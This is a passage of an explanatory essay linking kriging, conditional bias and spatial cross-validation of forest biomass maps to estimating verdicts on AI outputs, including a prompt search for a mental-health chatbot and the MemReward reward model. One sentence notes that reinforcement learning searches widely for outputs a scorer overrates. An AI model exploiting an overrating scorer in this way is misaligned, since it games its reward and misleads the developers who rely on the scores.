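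In *Conditional Bias in Kriging: Let's Keep It*, Nowak and Leuangthong make the most direct case for tolerating the bias. They simulated the grades in part of a British Columbia gold deposit that had more than 500 drill-holes, and used the simulation as the truth. They then sampled it with 156 imaginary drill-holes and kriged the blocks twice, once with 4 to 12 samples per estimate and once with 24 to 64. At a cut-off of 1 gram of gold per tonne, the estimates from fewer samples came closer to the true tonnage and grade, despite their strong conditional bias.

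At higher cut-offs, those estimates still missed 50–60% of the gold, but the estimates designed to reduce the bias missed as much as 70–80%. With 281 holes, the shortfalls were 20–30% and 30–50% respectively. So the biased estimates were better for totals, but still not good. Nowak and Leuangthong also object to how engineers use the calculated slope as a quality check. Like the kriging variance, the slope doesn't depend on the measured grades, so it is the same in rich and poor areas, although the bias is likely to be worse in the rich ones.

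Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the estimate is clear. For deciding whether to send a particular block to the mill or the waste heap, Deutsch and colleagues recommend minimizing conditional bias and squared error. On copper, oil-sand and zinc deposits, they found that using more samples per estimate generally reduced the squared error. Early in a project, the company instead needs to predict how much ore it will be able to pick out after it drills more closely, which it will do before mining. A smooth map understates that amount because it leaves out variation that the later drilling will reveal. Rossi and Badenhorst (2021), in *Conditional bias in resource estimation*, call conditional bias "a necessity" in these interim models.

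That overrates the biased estimates as a basis for designing a pit. The total has to be right, but a pit plan also commits the company to digging in particular places. Choosing those places from overestimates can be expensive, as the gold mine in Magri and Couble's study shows.

McLennan and Deutsch favour simulation, which avoids the choice. A computer generates many possible versions of the deposit, each of which matches the samples and varies as much as the real rock. A block's probability of being ore is the share of versions in which it exceeds the cut-off. In the nearest-sample example, a block whose sample is 2 standard deviations above the mean has a 60% chance of exceeding the cut-off, and a block whose sample is exactly average has an 11% chance. Averaging these probabilities over all blocks gives the correct overall proportion of ore, 15.9%, and the engineer still has an accurate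 probability for each block.

In their test, with 100 simulated versions, the predicted probabilities matched the share of blocks that were actually ore. The test was easy because they gave the simulation the variogram and distribution that had generated the deposit. Nowak and Leuangthong used a less accurate variogram, and the true gold content still fell within the range of their simulations.

The same calculation applies to right-or-wrong verdicts. If the imputed judgment is a probability, having no conditional bias means that 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are right, which machine-learning researchers call calibration. Suppose each of the 9,500 unchecked medical answers has a calibrated probability of 0.7. A developer who marks everything above 0.5 as right will report an accuracy of 100%. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the correct expectation of 6,650 right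 answers. Neither method identifies the expected 2,850 wrong answers, so a patient given one of the 9,500 still faces a 30% risk that it is wrong.

### Correcting the winners of a prompt search

Selection also creates conditional bias when direct tests of every candidate are noisy. Zhu and colleagues met this problem when they used SAGE to improve the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, the company tested up to three new prompts against the current one on randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. It measured next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day. The new prompt with the largest gain replaced the current one if it had passed checks for safety and sycophancy. In one cycle no candidate beat the current prompt, so the company kept it.

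The seven winners' measured gains compound to a total improvement of 29.4%. But the measurements had an average standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the company picked each winner because its measured gain was the largest. Zhu and colleagues therefore shrank each gain towards the average.

Their model treats each candidate's true gain θ as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The measured gain y is θ plus an independent error with variance s². The covariance of θ and y is then τ², and the variance of y is τ² + s², so the regression slope is

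b = τ² / (τ² + s²),

and the corrected gain is

μ + b(y − μ).

This is the slope from the ore problem, with the true gain in place of the true grade. It is also simple kriging from a single noisy measurement at the target itself. In place of stationarity, it requires the candidates from all eight cycles to come from one distribution of true gains. If they do, and the errors are independent, the formula also corrects for the selection, because once a prompt's measured gain is known, learning that it beat two others adds no information about its true gain.

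Zhu and colleagues estimated μ as 1.02% and τ as 1.88% from all 19 candidates, including the losers. The winner of the first cycle had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00, so

b = 1.88² / (1.88² + 5.00²) = 0.124,

and the corrected gain is 1.02 + 0.124 × (5.91 − 1.02) = 1.63%. More precise tests kept more of their measured gains:

| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | b | Corrected gain |
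|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00 | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07 | 0.27 | 2.53% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43 | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 2.16 | 0.43 | 1.91% |

The seven corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection process, subtracted the average exaggeration from each winner and got 11.1%. Product-wide retention rose by 13.7% over the same period, but they do not count this as confirmation because the app was changing in other ways.

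The corrected figure depends heavily on μ. Seven prompts with exactly the average gain of 1.02% would compound to 7.4%. With only 19 noisy candidates, the standard error of μ is roughly 0.8 percentage points. If μ were zero, the same formula would give a total of about 7.7%. The published interval treats μ and τ as known, so it is too narrow. The candidates in each cycle also shared a control group. If that group's retention was low by chance, all of their measured gains were too high, and the formula does not correct for this.

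None of this casts doubt on the direction of the correction, and more than half of the apparent improvement probably came from selecting the candidates with the best estimates. The company chose among at most three candidates at a time. Reinforcement learning searches far more widely for outputs that the scorer overrates, so a slope measured before training may not hold afterwards.

### Classes for thinly sampled ground

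Mining codes limit what a company may do with weakly supported estimates. The JORC Code, the Australasian standard for public reporting, classes mineral resources as inferred, indicated or measured, in order of increasing geological confidence. A company can convert only indicated and measured resources into reserves, the part of a deposit that it has shown to be worth mining. Inferred resources, however high their estimated grade, must first move into a higher class through more sampling. A comparable rule for the medical answers would let the developer use the scores of answers far from any verified case to choose what the doctors check next, but not to decide whether to release the model.

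The codes leave the method of classification to a "Competent Person", an expert responsible for endorsing the estimate (Mapeta and Rupprecht, *Guide memoire*, 2025). Barton and Dalrymple, geologists at the mining company IGO, describe the usual methods in AusIMM's *Mineral Resource Estimation Conference 2025* (2025). Most depend on the spacing of drill-holes or the number of samples near a block. Some experts instead set a statistical standard, such as a 90% probability that future production will be within 15% of the estimated grade and tonnage.

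Barton and Dalrymple consider these methods too narrow because they often don't account for bad data or mistaken geology. For IGO's nickel deposits in Western Australia, Barton and Dalrymple gave each block a confidence score from 0 to 1, combining several factors with weights based on the judgment of the company's geologists. Confidence in the geological interpretation counts for 49% of the score, the spacing and quality of the data for 23%, and measurements of rock density for 15%. The quality of the grade estimate itself, including how well the kriging performed, counts for only 13%.

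## Testing a map of Central African forests

A mining company eventually digs up the blocks it chose and learns how good its estimates were, but people who map the carbon in a tropical forest never get to check most of their map. They usually rely on cross-validation, which tests a model on measurements hidden from it, and the result depends on which measurements they hide. One model of Central African forests appeared to predict half of the variation between places when researchers hid points at random, but it predicted very little when they hid whole regions.

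### One model, two test results

Two well-known carbon maps of the tropics show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had good accuracy figures. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blamed how the mappers had tested those models. To show the problem, they built a similar model from an unusually large set of ground data, using forest inventories that measured 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots across 113 logging concessions in five countries. They used these measurements to calculate biomass, the mass of the trees above ground. They then averaged it over squares one kilometre across and kept the 28,225 squares that had enough plots and stable forest cover.

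They then trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 variables, nine from satellite images and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil. For the usual test, they randomly divided the squares into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. For the regional test, they divided the squares into 44 geographic clusters up to 150 km across and predicted each cluster from the others. They chose that size because the variogram showed that biomass was correlated at distances up to about 120 km.

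| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random groups | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 regional clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Guessing the mean everywhere | – | 82 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. The errors follow the same pattern as R². Compared with guessing the mean, the model reduces the squared error by about half in the random test and by 11% in the regional one.

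The size of a cluster is arbitrary, so Ploton and colleagues also varied the distance between test and training squares directly. For each of 1,000 test squares, they deleted every training square within a given radius, retrained the model and predicted the test square. R² was 0.50 with nothing deleted. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to practically zero beyond 100 km.

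Deleting a whole neighbourhood from the training data might also delete the only examples of its climate, making the test unfairly hard. The test therefore included a square only if its climate and satellite values stayed within the range of the training data left after the largest deletion. This safeguard is reasonable but incomplete, because a square could still pass if each value was within range but the combination was absent from the training data.

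### Why the random test looked so good

In the random test, almost every hidden square has a close neighbour in the training data. If a square has eight measured neighbours, each has about a one in ten chance of landing in the same group, so the chance that all eight are hidden with it is about one in 100 million. Neighbouring squares have similar biomass, so a model can score well by working out roughly where a square is and predicting the biomass it learned for nearby squares.

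Ploton and colleagues found good evidence that their model did this. A second random forest, given only each square's coordinates, predicted biomass about as well as the first at every deletion radius. They also predicted the coordinates from the 36 variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. The climate and satellite data therefore identify a place fairly precisely, even if they contain little information about its biomass. A standard check for spatial patterns in a model's errors would have missed this, because the errors in the random test showed none.

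The effect appears even in a simple model. Simple kriging from a single verified point, with the covariance e^(−h) of the earlier examples, gives an estimate whose squared correlation with the true value is e^(−2h). That is 0.82 when the hidden point is 0.1 units from the verified one, 0.37 at 0.5 units and 0.02 at 2 units. A tester can therefore get any of these figures from the same estimator by changing the distance to the hidden points.

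Other published maps may have the same weakness. A global map of soil nematodes, built from 73 predictors, had a reported R² of 0.86 in a random test, and Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 on the same data from coordinates alone. They argue that the older carbon maps would be no better than kriging the underlying measurements, and that the models behind them would not transfer to another region or to future conditions, but they do not conclude that the maps are wrong. They also allow that other ways of processing the satellite data might work better.

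### The case against holding out regions

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that regional tests can be badly wrong in the other direction. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area and compare it with each test's estimate. They drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest with 28 variables and ran the tests, repeating this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the squares.

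When the squares were evenly spaced or scattered at random, random cross-validation gave nearly the right error on average. When they were clustered, it underestimated the error. Both of Ploton's regional methods overestimated the error, and the one that deletes a neighbourhood did so severely under all three placements.

With 500 squares scattered at random over 1.5 million square kilometres, a typical place on the map is, by a rough calculation, about 28 km from the nearest square. The deletion test used a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the distance over which biomass in that region was correlated. It therefore measured the error of predictions made from data at least 350 km away, and the map contained hardly any such predictions.

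Wadoux and colleagues see a contradiction in the regional approach. It requires test points to be far from the training points, so that they are independent, but also close to them, to avoid extrapolation. They recommend instead checking the map at a new random sample of locations, which needs no correction for the similarity of neighbours. A test point next to a training point does not bias the test if such points are as common in the test as on the map.

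The results of the two studies are compatible because each kind of test measures error at a different distance from the nearest measurement. The logging inventories form dense clusters with large unmeasured areas between them, so a random test measures accuracy within the clusters and a regional test measures it well outside them. The map contains places of both kinds, so its overall accuracy lies between the two figures, depending on how many places are at each distance. Ploton and colleagues had drawn a map that is more useful than either figure. It gives each square the R² that their deletion test found at that square's distance from the nearest measurement.

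Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of the test. Wadoux and colleagues complain that nobody has defined what it means to validate a mapping model as opposed to a map. But the comparison with the coordinates-only model does test whether the satellite and climate variables contribute anything. A map can be accurate near its measurements even if these variables contribute nothing, but they need to contribute a great deal if someone wants to apply the model to a new country or use next year's satellite images to detect damage.

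### Matching the test to the use

If accuracy depends on distance, one remedy is to hide measurements so that the distances in the test match those on the map. *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (Milà, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for small datasets, hiding one point at a time. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to groups of points, which cut the computing time for 4,000 clustered points from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

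The method begins with two lists of distances. One gives the distance from every place on the map to the nearest measured point, and the other gives the distance from every hidden point to the nearest point left in the training data. To compare them, the program plots for each list the share of distances below r, and calculates the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr.

If the lists are equally long, W is the average gap between their distances, paired in sorted order. Suppose four places on a map are 10, 20, 60 and 110 km from the nearest measurement. A random test with distances of 1, 1, 2 and 4 km has W = 48 km. A test with distances of 10, 25, 50 and 105 km has W = 5 km, and its result is a much better guide to the map's accuracy.

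The program first checks whether the measured points are closer to one another than the places on the map are to them. If they aren't, it assigns the points to groups at random. Otherwise it sorts the points into clusters, merges the clusters into the required number of groups and calculates W. It tries up to 100 numbers of clusters, from a few large ones to one cluster per point, and keeps the grouping with the smallest W.

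In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, this gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five sampling patterns that the 2024 study tried, although the estimates varied more when the points were strongly clustered. The size of W explained at least 60% of the variation in the gap between estimated and true accuracy, so a mapper can take a large W as a sign that the test is unreliable.

*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) repeated the Amazon experiment with matched tests and two further sampling patterns. It describes interpolation and extrapolation as the ends of a continuum, since a large gap between clusters is much like a new region even when measured points surround it. The matched test was reliable for random, patchy and clustered samples. When all the samples came from one region and the map covered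 another, even the matched test overestimated the map's accuracy, because regrouping the samples can't test conditions that the data don't contain.

### The area of applicability

A matched test gives an average for the whole map. A user also needs to know at which places that average is relevant. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a method for marking the places where it is, which they call the area of applicability. It measures distance between the values of the predictor variables, such as rainfall and temperature, rather than in kilometres. The steps are:

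1. Scale every variable by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each scaled variable by its importance to the model. For a random forest, the importance is the increase in squared error when someone shuffles that variable's values. Distances along a variable that the model ignores then count for little.
3. For a new place k, calculate the straight-line distance d_k to the nearest training point in these weighted variables.
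4. Divide by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training points. This gives the dissimilarity index, DI_k = d_k / d̄. An index of 0 means that a training point has identical values, and an index above 1 means that the nearest training point is farther away than two training points typically are from each other.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, but measure its distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation group. Discard outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile. The largest remaining value is the threshold.
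6. Mark a new place as outside the area if its index exceeds the threshold.

In their illustration, training points are 124.1 apart on average, and a new point is 114.05 from its nearest neighbour. Dividing the second distance by the first gives the new point an index of 0.92, which puts it outside.

The fifth step makes the area depend on the test. A random test on clustered data hides points that have close neighbours, so it produces a low threshold and a small area. Hiding whole clusters instead produces a higher error and a larger area. Meyer and Pebesma showed this with 500 simulated measurements in 50 tight clusters. The random test gave an error of 0.019, and the true error within its small area was 0.022. Hiding whole clusters gave an error of 0.036, and the true error within the much larger area was 0.046. The random test's error was therefore roughly accurate within its small area,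 and the usual mistake is to quote it for the entire map.

They also ran 972 simulations with randomly placed measurements. On average, the true error agreed with the cross-validation error inside the area and was considerably higher outside. In one example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. A common alternative, the disagreement among a random forest's trees, did not follow the true error in that example. Far from the data, the trees may all give the same wrong answer because none of them was trained on similar cases.

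### Counting the neighbours

The dissimilarity index depends on one training point, which might be an isolated outlier. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many training points are within the threshold distance of a new place. A count of zero means the place is outside the area of applicability, and a count of one means only one similar training point supports the prediction.

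They tested the count of neighbours on a simulated variable across Europe, using 100 measurements that were either scattered at random or placed in ten clusters. For each design, they used the cross-validation results to fit two curves, one predicting error from the dissimilarity index and the other from the count. The count curve matched the true errors better. Its R² was 0.74 for the scattered measurements and 0.71 for the clustered ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.40 for the index curve. Places inside the area but with few neighbours had errors larger than the cross-validation error. On a real map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had a low index but also a low count, so the index alone made those predictions look better supported than they were.

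Ten near-identical training points add ten to the count, whereas kriging gives little extra weight to a measurement that repeats its neighbour. Counts from different models are also not comparable. In the same simulation, places on the map averaged 31 similar training points under the clustered design and 18 under the random one, yet the true error inside the area was larger under the clustered design, at 0.078 against 0.044. This is probably because hiding clusters raised the threshold, so less similar points counted as neighbours. Schumacher and colleagues have not yet made the count part of the boundary, and suggest reporting it alongside.

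### What the distance cannot detect

All of these measures depend on the chosen variables. If soil chemistry strongly affects biomass and the model doesn't include it, two forests can have an index near zero and very different biomass. The scale of a variable matters too. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can move the boundary of the area considerably. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that weighting variables by importance has no formal statistical justification, and they call the area a precondition for reliable predictions but say it doesn't guarantee them.

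The index is calculated from the predictors alone, so it also misses changes in how they relate to the quantity being mapped. Suppose loggers have taken the largest trees from one forest and left another untouched, and both have the same rainfall, slope and greenness from above. The index would still class the logged forest as familiar. Frias's reversed drug-trial instruction shows a similar failure in language, since its cosine distance of 0.04 from the original would put it well inside most thresholds.

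The favourable results for the index and the count also come from simulations in which the mapped variable was a clear function of the climate predictors, so most errors came from gaps in the data. Distance explains less of the error where the predictors are weak. Even in the 972 simulations, the local error that Meyer and Pebesma estimated from the index agreed only loosely with the true local error, with an average R² of 0.21. Largely the same group also invented and tested distance matching, the area of applicability and the neighbour count.

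### A recipe for imputed verdicts

The developer can apply the same procedure to AI outputs, treating the 500 verified medical answers as the measured points and the 9,500 unchecked ones as the map. Matching distances works the same way here, because it needs only a distance between any two cases. Until the developer measures whether errors grow with distance, that claim rests on an analogy with the forest map, and the evidence from routing suggests that single verdicts may be hard to predict even from close neighbours.

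1. Calculate the distance from each unchecked answer to the nearest verified one. If a reward model supplies the verdicts, its own internal representation of the answers is probably a better basis than a general-purpose embedding, for the same reason that mappers weight variables by importance.
2. Hide verified answers in groups, chosen so that their distances to the remaining ones match the distances from the first step. A random split, such as the one used for MemReward, is suitable if the verified answers are a random sample of all the answers. Rewrites of one answer belong in the same group if the unchecked answers have no such near-copies.
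3. Impute the hidden verdicts and report their accuracy by distance. Compare it with the accuracy of always giving the commonest verdict, and with a rule that knows only the topic or source of the question. That rule corresponds to the model that knew only coordinates. If it does as well as the reward model, the reward model may have learned which topics are easy and little about which answers are right.
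4. Set a threshold from the distances in the test, and send answers beyond it to a doctor. Do the same for answers with very few verified neighbours, counting near-copies once.
5. Repeat the procedure as training changes the policy, since its new answers may be farther from the verified ones.

The choice of test can matter a great deal. Suppose, for example, that the imputed verdicts are right for 90% of answers close to a verified case, 75% of those at a middle distance and 60% of those far away.

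| | Close | Middle | Far | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out of verified answers | 80% | 15% | 5% | 86% |
| The 9,500 unchecked answers | 30% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Hold-out of whole medical specialties | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

A developer who can't find groups with the right distances can still measure accuracy in each band and weight the bands by their share of the unchecked answers, which gives the 75% in the middle row. This works only if accuracy at a given distance is the same for checked and unchecked answers. That is unlikely if the doctors checked only routine questions and the unchecked answers concern rare diseases. The far band may then have no verified cases, in which case the developer should report how many answers are out of range and give no accuracy figure for them.

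## Rewards spread over a graph of similar answers

Kriging estimates an unchecked case from the verified cases alone. Graph methods also use the other unchecked cases, because a chain of similar answers can connect two answers that have little in common. Luo and colleagues used this idea in MemReward, which trains a language model when only a fifth of the training questions have known answers. MemReward extends label propagation, a much simpler method that is kriging with a different measure of distance.

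### Averaging over neighbours

In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) start with a graph that has one node for every case, checked or unchecked. The edge between cases i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger the more similar they are. Verified nodes keep their verdicts of 1 or 0, and every other node takes the weighted average of its neighbours:

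fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

A computer can find these values by repetition. It gives the unchecked nodes any starting values, replaces each with the average of its neighbours, and continues until the values stop changing. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, also derives the solution directly. Let P be the matrix of weights with each row divided by its sum, U the unchecked nodes, V the verified ones and y their verdicts. The averaging rule then reads f_U = P_UU f_U + P_UV y, so

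f_U = (I − P_UU)⁻¹ P_UV y.

The inverse exists as long as every unchecked node has a path to a verified one.

A chain of four nodes with equal weights runs from a verified 1 through a and b to a verified 0. The rule gives a = (1 + b)/2 and b = (a + 0)/2, so a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. In matrix form, P_UU has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), and P_UV y is (½, 0). The inverse of I − P_UU has rows (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3), and multiplying it by (½, 0) gives the same values, (2/3, 1/3).

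These values are also probabilities. Suppose a walker starts at a and moves to a random neighbour at each step, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Its chance of reaching the verified 1 before the verified 0 is 2/3.

### The variance on a graph

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty obtain the same values from a probability model, a Gaussian field, in which similar cases are likely to have similar values. With a suitable choice of scale, the probability density of a set of values is proportional to

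exp(−½ Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²),

where the sum runs over the edges. Label propagation gives the mean of this field, given the verdicts. To get the variances, write down a matrix with each unchecked node's total edge weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ elsewhere, and invert it. For the chain, the matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). So a and b each have a variance of 2/3.

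If a further node, c, is connected only to b, it has the same estimate as b, 1/3. Its variance is 5/3, which is b's 2/3 plus 1 for the extra edge. Each node added to the end of this branch also has an estimate of 1/3, but its variance is 1 higher than the previous node's. In the earlier kriging example, estimates beyond the last verified point fell back towards the mean instead.

The mathematics is the same as in kriging. Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani showed in *Semi-supervised learning* that the field is a Gaussian process whose covariance comes from the graph. Dunlop, Slepčev and colleagues (2018) describe the method as a generalisation of kriging in *Large Data and Zero Noise Limits of Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. If each edge were a wire whose conductance equals its weight, the variogram between two nodes would be half the electrical resistance between them. On the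 chain, the resistance between two nodes is the number of edges between them, so the variogram is a straight line with no sill.

A mining engineer estimates the variogram from measured grades, while a developer who chooses the graph's edges and weights assumes it. Multiplying every weight by ten divides the variances by ten but leaves the estimates unchanged. The variance of a right-or-wrong verdict cannot exceed 0.25, so the 5/3 for c cannot be read directly as an error. It shows only that c has weaker support than b. To turn it into an error, the developer would have to rescale the variances to match the errors on hidden verified cases.

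### Why the values flatten

Label propagation can fail when few cases are verified. When Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty used it to sort scanned images of the digits 1 and 2, most of the unchecked images got values close to 1, which stood for the digit 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 classified most of them as 1s. They got much better results after rescaling the values to match the known proportions of the two digits, and they warned against trusting the graph fully.

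Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, proved that this is a general problem in two or more dimensions. With a fixed number of verified points and ever more unchecked ones, the solution becomes almost constant, with a narrow spike at each verified point. The method minimises the squared slope of the values, added up over the whole space. A spike of height 1 and width ε has a slope of about 1/ε over a volume of about εᵈ in d dimensions, so it costs about

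(1/ε)² × εᵈ = εᵈ⁻².

In one dimension, halving a spike's width doubles its penalty, so the best solution for evenly spread points is a straight line between verified ones, as on the chain. In three dimensions, halving the width halves the penalty. Two dimensions are the borderline case, but a spike with a logarithmic profile can still have an arbitrarily small penalty.

Nadler and colleagues showed the failure with 3,000 points in two overlapping round groups, with two labelled points in each. A straight line midway between the groups would misclassify about 2% of the points. Label propagation, with the cut-off halfway between the two labels, misclassified 45%. Stopping the repeated averaging after 1,000 rounds, before the values had settled, reduced the error to 17%.

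Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, show how many verified cases are enough when the graph links all points within a distance ε. If a share β of the points is verified, a random walker needs about 1/β steps to reach one and ends up about ε/√β from where it started. The method works if this distance is small compared with the width of the data, so β must be well above ε² when the width is 1.

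With 500 of the 10,000 medical answers verified, β is 5%, so the walker takes about 20 steps and travels about 4.5 edge lengths. If the answers filled a two-dimensional space evenly, neighbours would be about 1% of its width apart, and the walker would stay near its starting point. In 28 dimensions, the top of Li's range for a routing benchmark, neighbours would be about 72% of the width apart, since 10,000^(−1/28) = 0.72. A walker taking steps that long could end up almost anywhere, though the theorem assumes short edges and does not cover this case.

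Flattening also has a simple explanation in terms of the variogram. In a large, well-connected graph, as von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010) proved in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, the resistance between nodes u and v approaches

1/dᵤ + 1/dᵥ,

where dᵤ is the total weight of the edges at u. The distance between the nodes has dropped out, often with as few as 1,000 nodes and sooner in high dimensions. Half of this resistance is the variogram, so the variogram is all nugget. Kriging with such a variogram gives every unchecked case the same average of the verified verdicts, with each verdict weighted by its d because its nugget variance is 1/d. Calder and colleagues derive the same weighted average from the random walk. If 70% of the verified medical answers were right, every unchecked one would get a value of about 0.7.

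The proof only works if the number of neighbours grows with the size of the graph, but MemReward links each question to only seven others. According to *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs* (2026), the relation between resistance and distance in sparse graphs appears to be an open question.

Flattened values may still put the cases in a useful order. *Poisson Learning* (2020) traced nearly all of the trouble to one large constant added to every value, which explains why rescaling to the known proportions helped with the digits. But the developer loses any meaningful confidence in a single verdict, as Nadler and colleagues point out. Another remedy is to change the penalty to penalize spikes more heavily. Dunlop and colleagues show that this requires raising the matrix behind the penalty to a power greater than half the data's dimension, so above 14 for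 28-dimensional data. Ordinary label propagation works very well with a moderately low share of verified cases, according to *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024).

### How MemReward works

MemReward replaces the fixed averaging with a graph neural network. Such a network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it by mixing in the neighbours' lists, using weights that it learns from verified cases. Luo and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Meta, tested it on ten benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and programming. Together these had 5,546 training questions, and the researchers kept the answer keys for 1,108 of them, or 20%. Training then proceeds as follows:

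1. The untrained policy answers the 1,108 labelled questions, and a program checks its answers against the keys.
2. The program builds a graph with separate nodes for each question, each piece of reasoning and each final answer. It links every question to the seven most similar questions, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It links each piece of reasoning only to its own question and its own final answer.
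3. The network passes information along the links twice and learns to predict which answers are right. After this it stays frozen.
4. At each of 410 training steps, the policy writes eight new answers to each of 128 questions.
5. If a question has a key, the key determines the rewards. Otherwise the program attaches the question and its new answers to the graph, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if the network puts its probability of being right above 0.5, and 0 if not.
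6. GRPO updates the policy from both kinds of reward.

The 20% budget covers answer keys, not individual checks. The policy writes about 420,000 answers over the whole run, and about 84,000 of them can be checked automatically against the keys. Doctors doing the same checks would have to read each of those answers. Luo and colleagues also used the keys of another 2,217 questions to choose the best version of each model. Counting those, 43% of the questions used to develop the models had keys, although every method they compared had the same advantage.

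### The scores, and a coin toss

The table gives the percentage of 3,329 test questions that the trained models answered correctly. Most scores are averages over six runs, and single runs typically varied by about 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.

| Rewards for the unlabelled 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (labelled questions only) | 62.72 | 75.67 |
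| A language model trained as a classifier | 63.29 | 75.72 |
| Majority verdict of the seven nearest questions | 64.49 | 75.97 |
| Fixed label propagation | – | 75.97 |
| MemReward | 68.10 | 77.02 |
| MemReward, with each reward replaced by a coin toss | 67.09 | – |
| True verdicts | 70.47 | 79.12 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that, with MemReward, the larger model reached 97.3% of the score obtained with all the true verdicts, but training on the labelled questions alone reached 95.6%. MemReward closed 39% of the remaining gap on the larger model and 69% on the smaller. In a direct comparison on the larger model, it gained 246 questions and lost 201. About 29 of the net gain of 45 came from one benchmark of competition mathematics, and scores fell slightly on three of the other nine benchmarks.

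Fixed propagation and the nearest-neighbour vote barely improved on using no extra rewards because each gives the same reward to all eight new answers to a question. In the graph, those answers are linked only through the question, so under fixed averaging they all take its value, as c took the value of b. The neighbour vote also gives one verdict per question. GRPO compares each reward with the average of the eight, so equal rewards give the policy nothing to learn from. Similar questions can predict how many of the eight answers are right, but GRPO removes that information when it subtracts the average.

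MemReward can reward some of the eight answers and not others because its network also reads the embeddings of the reasoning and the final answer. In one example, a question about how many days a supply of juice would last, the policy had answered the seven nearest labelled questions correctly in 19 of 56 attempts. A vote would have marked all eight new answers wrong. The network gave the five correct answers probabilities of 0.58 to 0.77 and the three wrong ones less than 0.05. Luo and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the network succeeds.

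The coin-toss row comes from a robustness experiment in which the researchers flipped each predicted reward with a given probability. At 50%, every prediction becomes a coin toss, yet the smaller model still scored 67.09. That is 4.4 points above training on the labelled questions alone, and higher than the score with rewards from nearest neighbours or the trained classifier. So about four-fifths of MemReward's gain on this model remained when its predictions carried no information.

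Luo and colleagues attribute the robustness to the true rewards on the labelled questions and to GRPO's comparison of eight answers, which limits the effect of isolated mistakes. This explains why coin tosses do little harm, but not why they beat a run with the same true rewards and no coin tosses. The labelled-only run may have done worse because it repeated its questions more often. If it also lasted 410 steps, it went through its 1,108 questions about 47 times, while the other runs went through all 5,546 about nine times. Whatever the reason, the coin toss is the fairer baseline for judging the predictions, and MemReward beat it by one point on the smaller model. There is no such comparison for the larger model.

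### How accurate the predicted rewards were

On test answers from the untrained policy, the network predicted 83.8% of verdicts correctly, compared with 77.5% for the vote of the seven nearest questions and 73.5% for a simpler network given only the question. On the validation questions, 72% of the answers the network labeled right were right, it found 70% of the right answers, and its accuracy was 86%. These numbers imply that only about 24% of the validation answers were right, so a baseline that labeled every answer wrong would have been about 76% accurate.

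The neighbour vote barely improves on that rule, but the network beats it by about eight points. With only 24% of answers right, random pairs would agree about 63% of the time, so the 80% agreement between neighbouring questions is less impressive than it looks. At that rate of correct answers, the variogram's sill is about 0.18, and its value between close neighbours, about 0.10, is already more than half of that.

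The network's accuracy was lower once training had begun, at 74.9% over the first third of the run and 77.3% over the last third. Luo and colleagues call this stable, but the finished policy scored 77.0% on the test questions, so by the end, calling every answer right would have been about as accurate as using the network. The network could still be useful to GRPO if it ranked the eight answers to each question correctly. To show whether it did, Luo and colleagues would need to report its accuracy within each group of eight at several stages of training.

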